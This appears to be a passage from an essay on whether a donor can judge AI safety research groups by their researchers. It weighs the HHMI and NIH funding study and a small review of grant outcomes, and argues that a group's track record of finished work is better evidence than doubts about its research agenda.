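A donor who can't judge research agendas may hope to judge researchers instead. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit. According to MIT News, HHMI funds scientists for five years, often renews their funding, and encourages them to take risks. NIH reviews its grants on shorter cycles, agrees on results in advance, and is less forgiving of failure when deciding on renewals.

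Azoulay and colleagues compared how the work of HHMI-funded scientists and similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists changed over time. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of research. This is some evidence for Anna Salamon's view that researchers do their best work when they have secure funding.

But HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random. Azoulay and colleagues matched people on their past records, but HHMI's selectors may also have recognised promise that the records didn't show. If so, part of the difference came from good selection rather than generous terms. A donor might find that encouraging too, because some funders would then be able to identify unusually good researchers. But HHMI chooses from a small elite with long publication records, and a new AI safety group seldom has much of a record to judge. The blogger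 behind Nintil also suspects that the reported effect is too large to be true, and doubts that the approach would work as well on a larger scale.

Sempere's results suggest the same on a much smaller scale. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. He had enough information to rate only 17 grants, and experienced people may also leave more traces of their work online. Still, a donor can easily look at what a group has finished before.

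Doubts about competence therefore have better support than doubts about an agenda. If B's researchers have repeatedly failed to finish projects, the donor has the kind of evidence that seems to predict results. The studies of medicine and energy don't provide similar support for a donor who thinks B's premises are false, because they measured how productive funded projects were, mostly in established fields, and not whether a whole line of research would prove irrelevant.
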